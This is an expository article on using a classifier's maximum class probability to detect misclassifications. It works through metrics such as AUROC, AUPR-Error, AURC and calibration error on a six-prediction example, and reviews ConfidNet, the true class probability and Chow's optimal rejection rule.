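# The maximum class probability as a score for detecting misclassifications, and why calibration does not fix its ranking

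## Ranking predictions by confidence and measuring how well it works

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural-network classifiers usually give every class a probability and predict the class with the largest one, called the maximum class probability (MCP). MCP is the standard score for deciding which predictions to trust. A system acts on predictions with a high MCP and passes the rest to a person or a backup. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Critics say that MCP ranks errors poorly, because wrong and right predictions often get similar values, and that calibration, the usual way to correct misleading probabilities, does not help. Defenders answer that no score could do better if the probabilities were right, and that few alternatives beat MCP in practice. A third group blames modern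 training methods and looks for a better score in the network's raw outputs. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement, since the common ways of evaluating a ranking can give different results for the same scores.

### From logits to a decision

The last layer of a neural network gives one number per class. These numbers, the logits, can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

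pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its probability, and the sum runs over all classes. The MCP is the largest pₖ. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because of the exponential, a small change in the logits can change the MCP a lot. Raising the top logit from 4 to 5, for example, raises the MCP to 0.94. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, list "maximum softmax probability" and "softmax response" as other names for the MCP.

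In selective classification, an engineer sets a threshold, and the system accepts every prediction whose MCP is at or above it and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The selective risk at a given coverage depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring every MCP would change the threshold needed for that coverage, but the system would still accept the same predictions. When the aim is only to tell errors from correct predictions, researchers call the task failure prediction or misclassification detection.

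In an example with six predictions, four are correct, with MCPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two are errors, with MCPs of 0.93 and 0.60. In the table, the threshold drops past one prediction at a time.

| Lowest MCP accepted | That prediction is | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.95 | correct | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.93 | an error | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.90 | correct | 4/6 | 1/4 |
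| 0.70 | correct | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 0.60 | an error | 6/6 | 1/3 |

With no selection, the error rate is 2/6. Withholding the less confident half of the predictions leaves one error in three, which is the same rate. Withholding only the last prediction lowers the rate to 1/5. A threshold just above 0.93 removes both errors, but it also withholds four of the six predictions.

### The 2016 baseline

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) traces the use of softmax outputs as confidence scores to a 1995 paper by Cordella and colleagues. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the MCP the standard point of comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), film reviews,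 newsgroup posts and Reuters stories, and trained others to tag parts of speech in newspaper text and tweets. For each classifier, they compared the MCPs of correct and wrong predictions on the test examples. They also tested how well the MCP detects inputs of a kind absent from the training data.

In every misclassification task, wrong predictions tended to have lower MCPs than correct ones, and the difference was statistically significant. But the MCPs of wrong predictions were still high, averaging 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and an MNIST classifier given random noise had an average MCP of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability is misleading on its own but useful for comparing one example with another. The six predictions show the same pattern, since the errors have a fairly high average MCP of 0.77 but the correct predictions average 0.89.

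### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct, for every p between 0 and 1. Out of a hundred predictions at 0.8, eighty should be right. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions share the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

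ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. With five equal bins, the four example predictions above 0.8 share a bin with mean confidence 0.94 and accuracy 0.75. The predictions at 0.70 and 0.60 each have a bin to themselves, with gaps of 0.30 and 0.60. The weighted average is 0.28.

The choice of bins affects ECE. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, uses fifteen, as is common. Fifteen bins would give an ECE of 0.30 here, whereas a single bin would give 0.18, because the underconfident correct prediction at 0.70 would partly cancel the overconfident errors. ECE also does not compare correct predictions with errors, so a classifier can have a perfect ECE while ranking its errors no better than chance. *ShiftGuard* therefore reports calibration separately from ranking.

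### Comparing errors with correct predictions

The most common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half, so a random score gets 0.5. The six predictions make 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of a correct prediction and an error. All four correct predictions score above the error at 0.60, and two of them score above the error at 0.93, so AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

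In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) measured the MCP's AUROC on 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The values ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. People judging their own answers in psychology experiments tend to score between 0.6 and 0.75, though on quite different tasks.

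AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of tool-calling errors in language models, considers this a strength because it allows comparison between models with different error rates. It also means AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms an error detector raises for each real error. AUPR-Error takes these false alarms into account by measuring precision and recall as predictions are flagged from the lowest MCP upward. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, recall is the share of all errors flagged so far, and AUPR-Error is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, the first flagged prediction, at 0.60, is an error (precision 1), and reaching the second error takes four flags (precision 1/2). AUPR-Error is the average of these two precisions, 0.75, compared with 1/3 for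 random flagging. If each correct prediction appeared ten times, there would be forty of them and still two errors. AUROC would stay at 0.75, but AUPR-Error would fall to 0.55, because twenty correct predictions would come between the first error and the second.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, given below as percentages, show how much this matters. Random flagging would give an AUPR-Error equal to the error rate.

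| Task | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR-Error | Mean MCP on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7 | 97 | 48 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0 | 93 | 43 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 66 |
| Film reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 36 | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3 | 89 | 42 | 53 |
| Reuters stories, 6 subjects | 2.5 | 89 | 35 | 77 |
| Reuters stories, 40 subjects | 7.6 | 91 | 45 | 62 |
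| Tagging newspaper text | 3.7 | 96 | 51 | 71 |
| Tagging tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 53 | 69 |

The MCP finds errors better on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST according to AUPR-Error, but worse according to AUROC. The two measures disagree because errors are twelve times as common on CIFAR-100. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* normalises AUPR by the error rate for this reason. Dividing by the error rate puts MNIST at about 28 times chance and CIFAR-100 at 3 times. But the error rate also limits how high this ratio can go, and at CIFAR-100's rate of 20.7%, even a perfect ranking could not reach 5 times chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked researchers to report accuracy alongside these figures, and pointed out that a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR-Error.

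Some papers instead report AUPR-Success, which treats correct predictions as the positive class. This metric is not very informative when the classifier is accurate. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUPR-Success of 99.94% and an AUPR-Error of 37.70% for the MCP on one MNIST network.

The same network's false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 14.87%. This is the share of errors accepted when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions, which count as the positives. In the six-prediction example, the threshold has to fall to 0.70, which lets through one of the two errors, so the rate is 1/2. Other papers, including *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), count errors as the positives and measure the share of correct predictions a detector flags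 when it catches 95% of the errors. That also gives 1/2 here, but the two versions differ in general, so a figure is hard to use unless its convention is stated. Both versions measure performance at a single threshold, which is determined by the few positives that are hardest to detect.

### Risk, coverage and the classifier's accuracy

AUROC gives every misordered pair the same weight, wherever it sits in the ranking. Suppose the two errors had scored 0.75 and 0.72 instead of 0.93 and 0.60. AUROC would still be 6/8, because each error would outrank one correct prediction. But the risk at half coverage would fall from 1/3 to zero, which matters to anyone who plans to act only on the most confident predictions.

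The risk-coverage curve shows it, by plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Geifman and colleagues give the case of a CIFAR-100 network with an error rate of about 0.29 at full coverage and 0.06 at half coverage. To reduce such a curve to one number they proposed AURC, the area under it:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

where N is the number of predictions and Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident. Lower is better. Averaging the last column of the first table gives 0.186. Tied scores need care, because the order within a tie is arbitrary, and *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order.

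Part of any AURC is unavoidable. Even a perfect ranking, with every error at the bottom, has to accept the errors in the end, and in the example that costs 0.089. The excess AURC, or E-AURC, subtracts this amount and leaves 0.097. Geifman and colleagues meant the subtraction to allow comparison across problems, but it only partly succeeds. Galil and colleagues compared two imaginary models that give every prediction the same score and so cannot rank at all. The one with 80% accuracy gets an E-AURC of 0.178 and the one with 20% accuracy gets 0.318. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide by the E-AURC of a random ranking:

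NAURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) / (error rate − AURC of a perfect ranking)

A perfect ranking now scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the accuracy. The six predictions score 0.40.

Two risk-coverage curves can still cross, and then the areas under them do not show which classifier is better at the coverage a user needs. Galil and colleagues found an ImageNet classifier with better accuracy and AURC than a second classifier, but the first one's accuracy did not exceed 95% at any coverage. The second classifier's accuracy exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half.

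AURC also depends heavily on a few confident errors. An error at rank k raises the risk at every later step, by 1/k, then 1/(k + 1) and so on, which gives errors near the top a far larger share of the total. The error at 0.93 accounts for 0.158 of the example's 0.186, and the error at 0.60 for the remaining 0.028. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, the method with both the higher accuracy and the higher AUROC had the worse AURC, because of a handful of confident errors among 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or carried wrong labels. They propose replacing selective risk with the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. The area under that curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and accuracy a:

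AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Switching the metric from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of thirteen scoring methods on five of the six datasets. The objection about wrong labels is valid, but AUGRC lacks a useful property of AURC. Moving the errors from confidences of 0.93 and 0.60 to 0.75 and 0.72 leaves AUGRC unchanged.

Papers disagree on whether a measure of failure detection should also reward accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) uses only AUROC and the false positive rate, because a more accurate classifier can have a lower risk-coverage curve without being any better at detecting its errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue for AURC, because a method that alters the classifier can raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. In the example, if the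 prediction at 0.70 also becomes an error, accuracy falls from 4/6 to 3/6 and AURC worsens from 0.186 to 0.247, yet AUROC improves from 6/8 to 8/9. Galil and colleagues reply to a similar criticism that such cases are artificial, since a model that changed its prediction is unlikely to keep exactly the same score, and that the scores in the altered case do separate correct predictions from errors more cleanly.

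When the MCP is compared with other scores from the same network, the predictions stay the same, and so does the accuracy. E-AURC and NAURC then order the scores exactly as AURC does, and AUGRC orders them as AUROC does. The remaining choice, between AURC and AUROC, depends on how much extra weight a confident error deserves. Recent work often reports both kinds of measure. *B-CARE* (2026), which ranks the errors language models make when judging the stance of a text, leads with AUROC and also reports AURC, E-AURC and the error rate.

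### Overlap and the pictures of it

The overlap is the range of scores that correct predictions and errors share. In the example it runs from 0.70 to 0.93. If the two groups had identical distributions of scores, AUROC would be 0.5, and if every correct prediction scored above every error, it would be 1. One minus AUROC is the share of pairs of a correct prediction and an error that are in the wrong order, with ties again counting half. The width of the overlap is a poor guide to that share. A single mislabelled test image with an MCP of 0.99 can extend the overlap across most of the scale, but it would barely change AUROC in a test set with hundreds of errors. An AUROC of 0.5 also does not prove that the distributions match, since half the errors could score above all the correct predictions and half below.

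Histograms need similar caution. Corbière and colleagues illustrate the problem with the MCP by drawing the scores of correct and wrong CIFAR-10 predictions over each other, and the two shapes overlap considerably. The caption notes that both groups appear in relative density, which means that each shape has the same total area however many predictions it stands for. This is common practice, because the errors of an accurate classifier would otherwise be too few to see. It also makes errors look as frequent as correct predictions. If e is the error rate, and f(s) and g(s) are the heights of the error shape and the correct shape at score s, then the chance that a prediction with score s is wrong is

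e f(s) / [e f(s) + (1 − e) g(s)]

Where the two shapes are equally high, the chance that a prediction is wrong equals the error rate, e. With an error rate of 5%, the error shape must be 19 times as high as the other for a prediction to be as likely wrong as right. The version of the example with forty correct predictions would produce the same picture as the original six predictions. But among predictions scoring 0.90 or more, one in four is wrong in the original set and one in thirty-one in the larger set.

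## The case that the score fails by construction

Corbière and colleagues argued in 2019 that the scores of errors and correct predictions overlap because of how the MCP is defined. The MCP is the largest softmax output, whichever class it belongs to, so it is high "by design" for both groups. Their scores therefore share a range, and no threshold can separate them. Other researchers had already criticised softmax probabilities for poor calibration, for sensitivity to tiny malicious changes in the input, and for failing to flag inputs unlike the training data. A score could have all of those faults and still rank errors below correct predictions, so Corbière and colleagues treat the ranking as a separate problem. They add that temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, although this is exactly true only for two classes.

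Their main evidence is the CIFAR-10 histogram, in which errors and correct predictions overlap. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, also give counts, which are easier to interpret than densities. On SVHN, a set of digits from street-view photographs, their network made 1,186 errors on 26,032 test images, and 857 of them had an MCP above 1/2. On CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel, about 5.5 million of the 5.9 million wrong pixels had an MCP above 1/2.

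Correct predictions tend to get higher scores than errors, even though errors also get high scores. On SVHN, 99% of the correct predictions had an MCP above 1/2. The model misclassified 3.4% of the images above that mark and 61% of those below it.

Taking the maximum also does little to raise the scores. The largest of K probabilities that add up to one is at least 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. Wrong CIFAR-10 predictions in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments had an average MCP of 0.80. The definition guarantees only 0.1 of that, and the rest depends on what the network has learned to output.

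### The true class probability

Corbière and colleagues propose a different output as the measure of confidence, the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They call it the true class probability (TCP). If a network gives a photograph of a cat 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", the MCP is 0.7 and the TCP is 0.2. For an example with a correct label and K possible classes, the TCP comes with two guarantees:

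- if the TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is right;
- if the TCP is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong.

Both proofs use only the fact that the probabilities add up to one. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so the network predicts the true class. For the second guarantee, if the prediction is right, the true class has the largest of the K probabilities, which cannot be below their average, 1/K. A TCP below 1/K therefore means that the prediction is wrong.

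A true class probability (TCP) between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, can belong to either a correct prediction or an error. With three classes, outputs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give a correct prediction with a TCP of 0.40 if the first class is the true one. Outputs of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 give an error with a TCP of 0.42 if the second class is the true one, so the error scores higher than the correct prediction. With two classes, this range shrinks to the single point 1/2, and it widens as the number of classes grows.

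Few correct predictions fall in this range in practice. On SVHN, where the range is 0.1 to 0.5, it contained 686 of the 1,186 errors but only 206 of the 24,846 correct predictions. The TCP's AUROC was 99.95%, compared with 93.20% for the MCP. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the overlap may be small because the network is overconfident. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one class leaves little for the true class when it is wrong.

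They also defined a ratio variant, the TCP divided by the MCP. It equals 1 for every correct prediction and, except in ties, is below 1 for every error, so it separates the two groups completely for any number of classes. They expected it to be harder to learn because every correct prediction has the same target value.

### ConfidNet

Nobody knows the correct label when the classifier is in use, so the TCP is not available then. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict it from the input. The procedure has four steps:

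1. They train an ordinary classifier and freeze it, so that its predictions no longer change.
2. They feed the features from its penultimate layer into five new layers, which end in a single number between 0 and 1.
3. They compute the TCP of each training image, using its label, and train the new layers to minimise the squared error given below.
4. They copy the classifier's encoder, the part that turns an image into features, and train the copy together with the new layers for a few more passes over the data. The learning rate is much lower in this step, and they turn off dropout, the random disabling of units during training.

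L = (1/N) Σₙ (c(xₙ) − TCPₙ)²

Here c(xₙ) is ConfidNet's output for training image n. The classifier keeps its original encoder and still predicts the class, while ConfidNet supplies only the score. The MCP and ConfidNet therefore rank the same predictions with the same errors, so any difference in their results comes from the scores. The cross-entropy, the standard training loss for a classifier, is the negative logarithm of the TCP, so ConfidNet in effect estimates the classifier's loss on an image.

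### Results against the MCP

The table gives the 2019 results in percent, with the MCP's value first and ConfidNet's second. The perceptron is a small network with one hidden layer.

| Test set and network | AUROC | AUPR-Error | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 97.13 → 97.83 | 37.70 → 57.37 | 14.87 → 11.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.63 → 98.82 | 35.05 → 45.89 | 5.56 → 3.33 |
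| SVHN, convolutional | 93.20 → 93.44 | 48.18 → 50.72 | 31.28 → 28.58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.53 → 92.12 | 45.36 → 49.94 | 47.50 → 44.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.67 → 86.28 | 71.99 → 73.68 | 67.86 → 62.96 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 84.42 → 85.02 | 48.53 → 50.51 | 63.87 → 61.52 |

ConfidNet beat the MCP in every comparison, but always by less than one point of AUROC. On CIFAR-10, the share of misordered pairs fell from 8.47% to 7.88%, a net correction of about one misordered pair in fourteen. The net correction was about one in twenty-three on CIFAR-100 and one in four for the MNIST perceptron. AUPR-Error improved more, especially for that perceptron, which made only about 195 errors on 10,000 images. Trust Score, a rival method that compares distances to training examples, reached an AUPR-Error of 52.18% on the same perceptron.

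Correct predictions are the positives in the CIFAR-10 false positive rate of 47.50%, as Corbière and colleagues confirm in an appendix to their 2020 paper. The classifier was right on 92.19% of the 10,000 test images and wrong on 781. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions accepts 8,758 of them, along with 371 of the errors. It withholds the other 461 correct predictions and 410 errors.

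Almost half of the errors thus score above a threshold that 95% of the correct predictions also reach. Even these errors tend to score lower than correct predictions, given that the same network's AUROC means a random correct prediction outscores a random error more than nine times in ten. With ConfidNet, the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions accepts 351 errors, 20 fewer than before, and the error rate among accepted predictions falls from 4.1% to 3.9%. If errors were the positive class instead, a rate of 47.5% would describe a much worse detector, which would flag nearly 4,400 correct predictions to catch 95% of the errors.

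The 2020 paper repeats the image-classification experiments with averages over five runs. ConfidNet still outperformed the MCP, but its most striking gain, in AUPR-Error on the MNIST perceptron, fell from about 20 points to 12. The MCP averaged 47.25%, ten points above its 2019 figure, and ConfidNet averaged 59.72%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 91.18% with the MCP to 92.05% with ConfidNet, with standard deviations of about 0.3. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's AURC of 0.108 was better than the MCP's 0.113 but worse than the 0.101 of MC Dropout, which averages the outputs of many passes through the classifier with dropout left on.

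Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, accepts the argument and calls the MCP "inherently flawed", but objects to ConfidNet's training loss. The loss treats errors and correct predictions alike, so the far more numerous correct predictions dominate, and it does not use the guarantee at 1/K. Tsiligkaridis added penalties that push the predicted TCP of errors down towards 1/K and keep that of correct predictions above it. He also replaced the classifier with a Dirichlet network, which outputs a distribution over probability vectors instead of a single vector.

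In his experiments, the benefit of using a learned TCP with an ordinary classifier varied widely. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 89.22% for the MCP to 92.92%, which removes a third of the misordered pairs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it rose only from 91.85% to 91.94%, and AUPR-Error fell slightly. The full method reached an AUROC of 93.79% on CIFAR-10 and 93.42% on Fashion-MNIST. Some of its gains in AUPR-Error are hard to interpret because the Dirichlet network makes different errors and the comparison doesn't include accuracies. On Fashion-MNIST, switching to that network while keeping the MCP raised AUPR-Error from 47.09% to 61.59% with almost no change in AUROC, and a higher error rate could explain this.

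### How the label separates the two groups

The TCP's near-perfect AUROC does not show that a far better score than the MCP can be learned, because the TCP differs from the MCP only on errors. When a prediction is correct, the predicted class is the true class, so the two scores are equal. When it is wrong, the probabilities of the predicted and true classes sum to at most 1, so the TCP is at most 1 − MCP. Replacing the MCP with the TCP therefore leaves the score of every correct prediction unchanged and lowers the score of every error, with the largest drops for the most confident errors.

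In the six-prediction example from the previous section, the errors' scores drop from 0.93 to at most 0.07 and from 0.60 to at most 0.40. The lowest score for a correct prediction stays at 0.70, so AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1. Making this change requires knowing which predictions were errors. This dependence is clearer in the ratio variant, where a value of 1 means the prediction was correct.

The TCP can separate correct predictions from errors perfectly even when the errors can't be predicted from the input. Suppose there are two classes, and each label is drawn at random with a 70% chance of being the first class, whatever the input. A classifier that always outputs 0.7 and 0.3 has the probabilities exactly right. It is wrong on 30% of inputs, but the input doesn't help predict which ones, so any score computed from the input has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Yet the TCP is 0.7 on every correct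 prediction and 0.3 on every error, so its AUROC is 1.

The same difficulty affects a criticism that Corbière and colleagues make of entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. They point out that a correct prediction with outputs of 0.65 and 0.35 has the same entropy as a wrong one with outputs of 0.35 and 0.65. But the MCP is also 0.65 in both cases, and the TCP differs only because it is computed using the label.

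### What a score can estimate without the label

In use, a confidence score can depend only on the input. Suppose that ConfidNet had unlimited training data and could represent any function. For a given input x, let Pₖ(x) be the true probability that the label is class k, and pₖ(x) the classifier's probability for that class. The TCP is then pₖ(x) with probability Pₖ(x). The single guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, so ConfidNet would output the expected TCP:

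τ(x) = Σₖ Pₖ(x) pₖ(x)

In the coin-toss case this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for every input, and the perfect separation disappears.

If the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, the expected true class probability (TCP) is the sum of their squares, Σₖ pₖ(x)². With two classes and a maximum class probability (MCP) of m, this sum is m² + (1 − m)², which increases as m goes from 1/2 to 1. Training a model to predict the expected TCP would therefore reproduce the ranking that the MCP already gives.

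The sum of squares needs no second network because it can be computed from the softmax outputs. It equals the probability that two labels drawn independently from the classifier's predicted probabilities match. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses it as an error detector, alongside a version based on the MCP. The paper also shows that the best possible detector rejects the inputs with the highest true probability of error. When the classifier's probabilities are right, that probability is 1 − MCP, so no other score, including the sum of squares, can improve on the MCP's ranking.

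With three or more classes, the sum of squares can rank inputs worse than the MCP does. Take one input with true probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The prediction for the second input is more likely to be right, and the MCP ranks it higher. But the sums of squares are 0.52 and 0.46, so a perfectly trained ConfidNet would put the two in the wrong order. The disagreement matters less at high confidence. With ten classes, the sum of squares can rank an input with an MCP of 0.90 only above inputs whose MCP is below about 0.905, whereas it can rank one with an MCP of 0.60 above inputs with an MCP of up to about 0.71.

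Any gain that ConfidNet makes over the MCP must therefore come from errors in the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a two-class network gives blurred images an MCP of 0.95 but is right on only 60% of them, and gives sharp images an MCP of 0.90 but is right on 98%. The MCP ranks the blurred images higher only because the network's probabilities for them are wrong. The expected TCP is 0.59 for the blurred images and 0.88 for the sharp ones, so a second network that learned to recognise blur would reverse the order.

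Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), repeats the claim that the MCP is high by design, but another chapter gives an explanation much closer to this one. It notes that the quality of both the MCP and entropy depends on how well the model has fitted the data. Its example is a classifier trained on nine points from three overlapping clusters. The classifier's class boundaries are far from optimal, so its uncertainty can be low where the classes overlap and high where they do not.

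### Where ConfidNet's gain comes from

In the variants that Corbière and colleagues tested, much of ConfidNet's gain over the MCP came from retraining the encoder copied from the classifier. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, new layers on top of frozen features raised AUPR-Error from the MCP's 45.36% to 46.44%, and retraining the copied encoder raised it to 49.94%. On CIFAR-100, in five-run averages, the new layers alone scored 71.30%, the same as the MCP, and retraining the encoder raised this to 73.55%. The frozen features apparently helped little in finding the classifier's mistakes on these images.

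A copied encoder also doubles the computation, so the thesis compares ConfidNet with the MCP of two averaged networks. On CIFAR-10, the pair's AUROC was 92.26%, close to ConfidNet's 92.39% and well above the single network's 91.45%, but its AUPR-Error was much lower than ConfidNet's, at 48.81% against 54.00%. However, averaging changes the predictions, and *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* warns against comparing these measures across models that make different errors. If the pair makes fewer errors, its AUPR-Error will be lower for the same quality of ranking.

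The gains do not increase with the classifiers' ECE. The MNIST perceptron had an ECE of 0.37% and gained most in AUPR-Error, whereas the CIFAR-100 network had an ECE of 22.37% and gained little. A classifier with low ECE can still gain because over- and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, and a second network may be able to tell those inputs apart.

Even a perfect estimate of the expected TCP would keep some of the classifier's mistakes. With two classes, an MCP of m and a correctness probability of η, the expected TCP is

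τ = ½ + ½ (2η − 1)(2m − 1)

The score therefore still rises with the classifier's confidence m, even when that confidence is misplaced. A prediction with probability η = 0.90 of being right and m = 0.70 scores 0.66. One with η = 0.75 and m = 0.99 is less likely to be right but scores 0.75. A network trained directly on whether each prediction was right would estimate η and avoid this problem.

Corbière and colleagues also tried training on right-or-wrong labels with the cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUROC of 91.94% and an AUPR-Error of 47.95%, better than the MCP but below the TCP version's 92.12% and 49.94%. On SVHN its AUROC was 92.76%, below even the MCP's. Although the TCP is the less suitable target in theory, they suggest that it works better for training because it gives each prediction a finely graded value, which helps when there are few errors to learn from.

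The shortage of errors also affects the choice of training images. ConfidNet learns from the same images as the classifier, whose probabilities look better on those images than on new ones. The CIFAR-100 network was right on about 96% of its training images and 66% of its test images. The classifier's mistakes on held-out images would be more like its mistakes on new ones, but the 2019 experiments held out only a tenth of the training data. That left about 120 errors to learn from for the MNIST perceptron, compared with about 900 in the training set. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the held-out images, its AUPR-Error for the perceptron fell from 57.34% to 33.41%, below the MCP's 37.70%. It also fell below the MCP on SVHN and on the convolutional MNIST network, and all three results held in averages over five runs. The held-out images helped only on CIFAR-100, where the classifier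 makes many errors on new images, and the gain was less than 0.3 points. A larger held-out set would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

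## The case that the score is optimal and hard to beat

Defenders of the MCP explain ConfidNet's small gains over it with a theorem that predates deep learning. The theorem identifies the best possible score for deciding which predictions to withhold, and the MCP equals that score when the classifier's probabilities are correct. Trained networks never have exactly correct probabilities, so the defenders also rely on large, fair comparisons of the MCP with other scores.

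### Chow's rule

In 1957 Chi-Keung Chow studied character-recognition systems that could withhold an answer, and a paper of 1970 gives the rule for when they should. A wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and withholding costs a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the correctness probability, the true chance that the prediction on input x is right. Accepting the prediction then costs 1 − η(x) on average, and withholding it costs ε, so the cheapest policy is to accept when

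η(x) > 1 − ε

If withholding a prediction is a tenth as bad as making an error, the system should act only on predictions with more than a 90% chance of being right. The classifier should predict the class with the largest true probability, because that maximizes η(x), the chance that the prediction is right.

The cost of withholding a prediction is often hard to state. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out that this cost may not have the same units as the cost of an error. They therefore analyse two other formulations. One maximises coverage under a limit on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, illustrate both with a bank that scores loan applications. The bank can set the coverage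 according to how many applications its staff have time to review, or limit the error rate and work out how many staff it needs.

Franc and colleagues proved that the solution to all three problems is to accept predictions with η(x) above a threshold and withhold those below it, and that only the threshold differs between problems. The result also holds for any fixed classifier, however poor, as long as η(x) refers to that classifier's own predictions.

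### The proof by exchange

For a fixed classifier and coverage, a simple exchange shows why. Suppose a selection rule accepts a group of inputs with η = 0.70 and withholds another group with η = 0.90, and each group makes up 1% of all inputs. Accepting the second group instead of the first leaves the coverage unchanged. The errors from the accepted group fall from 0.3% of all inputs to 0.1%. If the coverage is one half, the selective risk falls by 0.4 percentage points. In general, exchanging groups of share δ at coverage c lowers the selective risk by

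δ × (η of the withheld group − η of the accepted group) / c

An exchange of this kind is possible whenever the rule accepts an input with a lower η than one it withholds. An optimal rule leaves no such exchange to make, so it accepts the inputs with the highest η. If many inputs have η equal to the threshold, accepting all of them might overshoot the target coverage, so the optimal rule accepts a random fraction of them.

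The order of the inputs is the same at every coverage. Ranking by η therefore gives the lowest possible risk-coverage curve at every point, and the lowest expected AURC. It also gives the highest expected AUROC, by an argument that *Know When to Abstain* (2025) bases on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem about choosing between two hypotheses. By that lemma, the best test of whether a prediction is correct uses the ratio of two densities: how common the input is among correct predictions, and how common it is among errors. With a for the classifier's accuracy, Bayes' theorem turns this ratio into

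[η(x) / (1 − η(x))] × [(1 − a) / a]

The second factor is the same for every input, so the ratio rises and falls with η(x), and the two give the same ranking.

Any increasing function of η would rank inputs equally well. Franc and colleagues call a score proper if it puts any two inputs with different risks in the right order. A classifier could thus report 0.99 when the true probability is 0.80, and 0.95 when it is 0.60, and still rank the inputs perfectly.

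### When the MCP is that score

If a classifier's probabilities are the true ones, the MCP equals η(x), the probability of the predicted class, and is therefore optimal. Franc and colleagues describe the MCP as a "plug-in" rule, meaning that it uses the classifier's estimated probabilities where Chow's rule uses the true ones.

Even an optimal score can overlap for errors and correct predictions. For example, if a two-class model has exactly correct probabilities and its MCPs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of its predictions are wrong and its expected AUROC is 13/18, or about 0.72. No other score computed from the input can beat that. One in ten predictions with an MCP of 0.90 is wrong, and no such score can separate those errors from the correct predictions. The overlap that Corbière and colleagues plot for CIFAR-10 would therefore be a flaw only if some other score, available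 without the label, had less of it.

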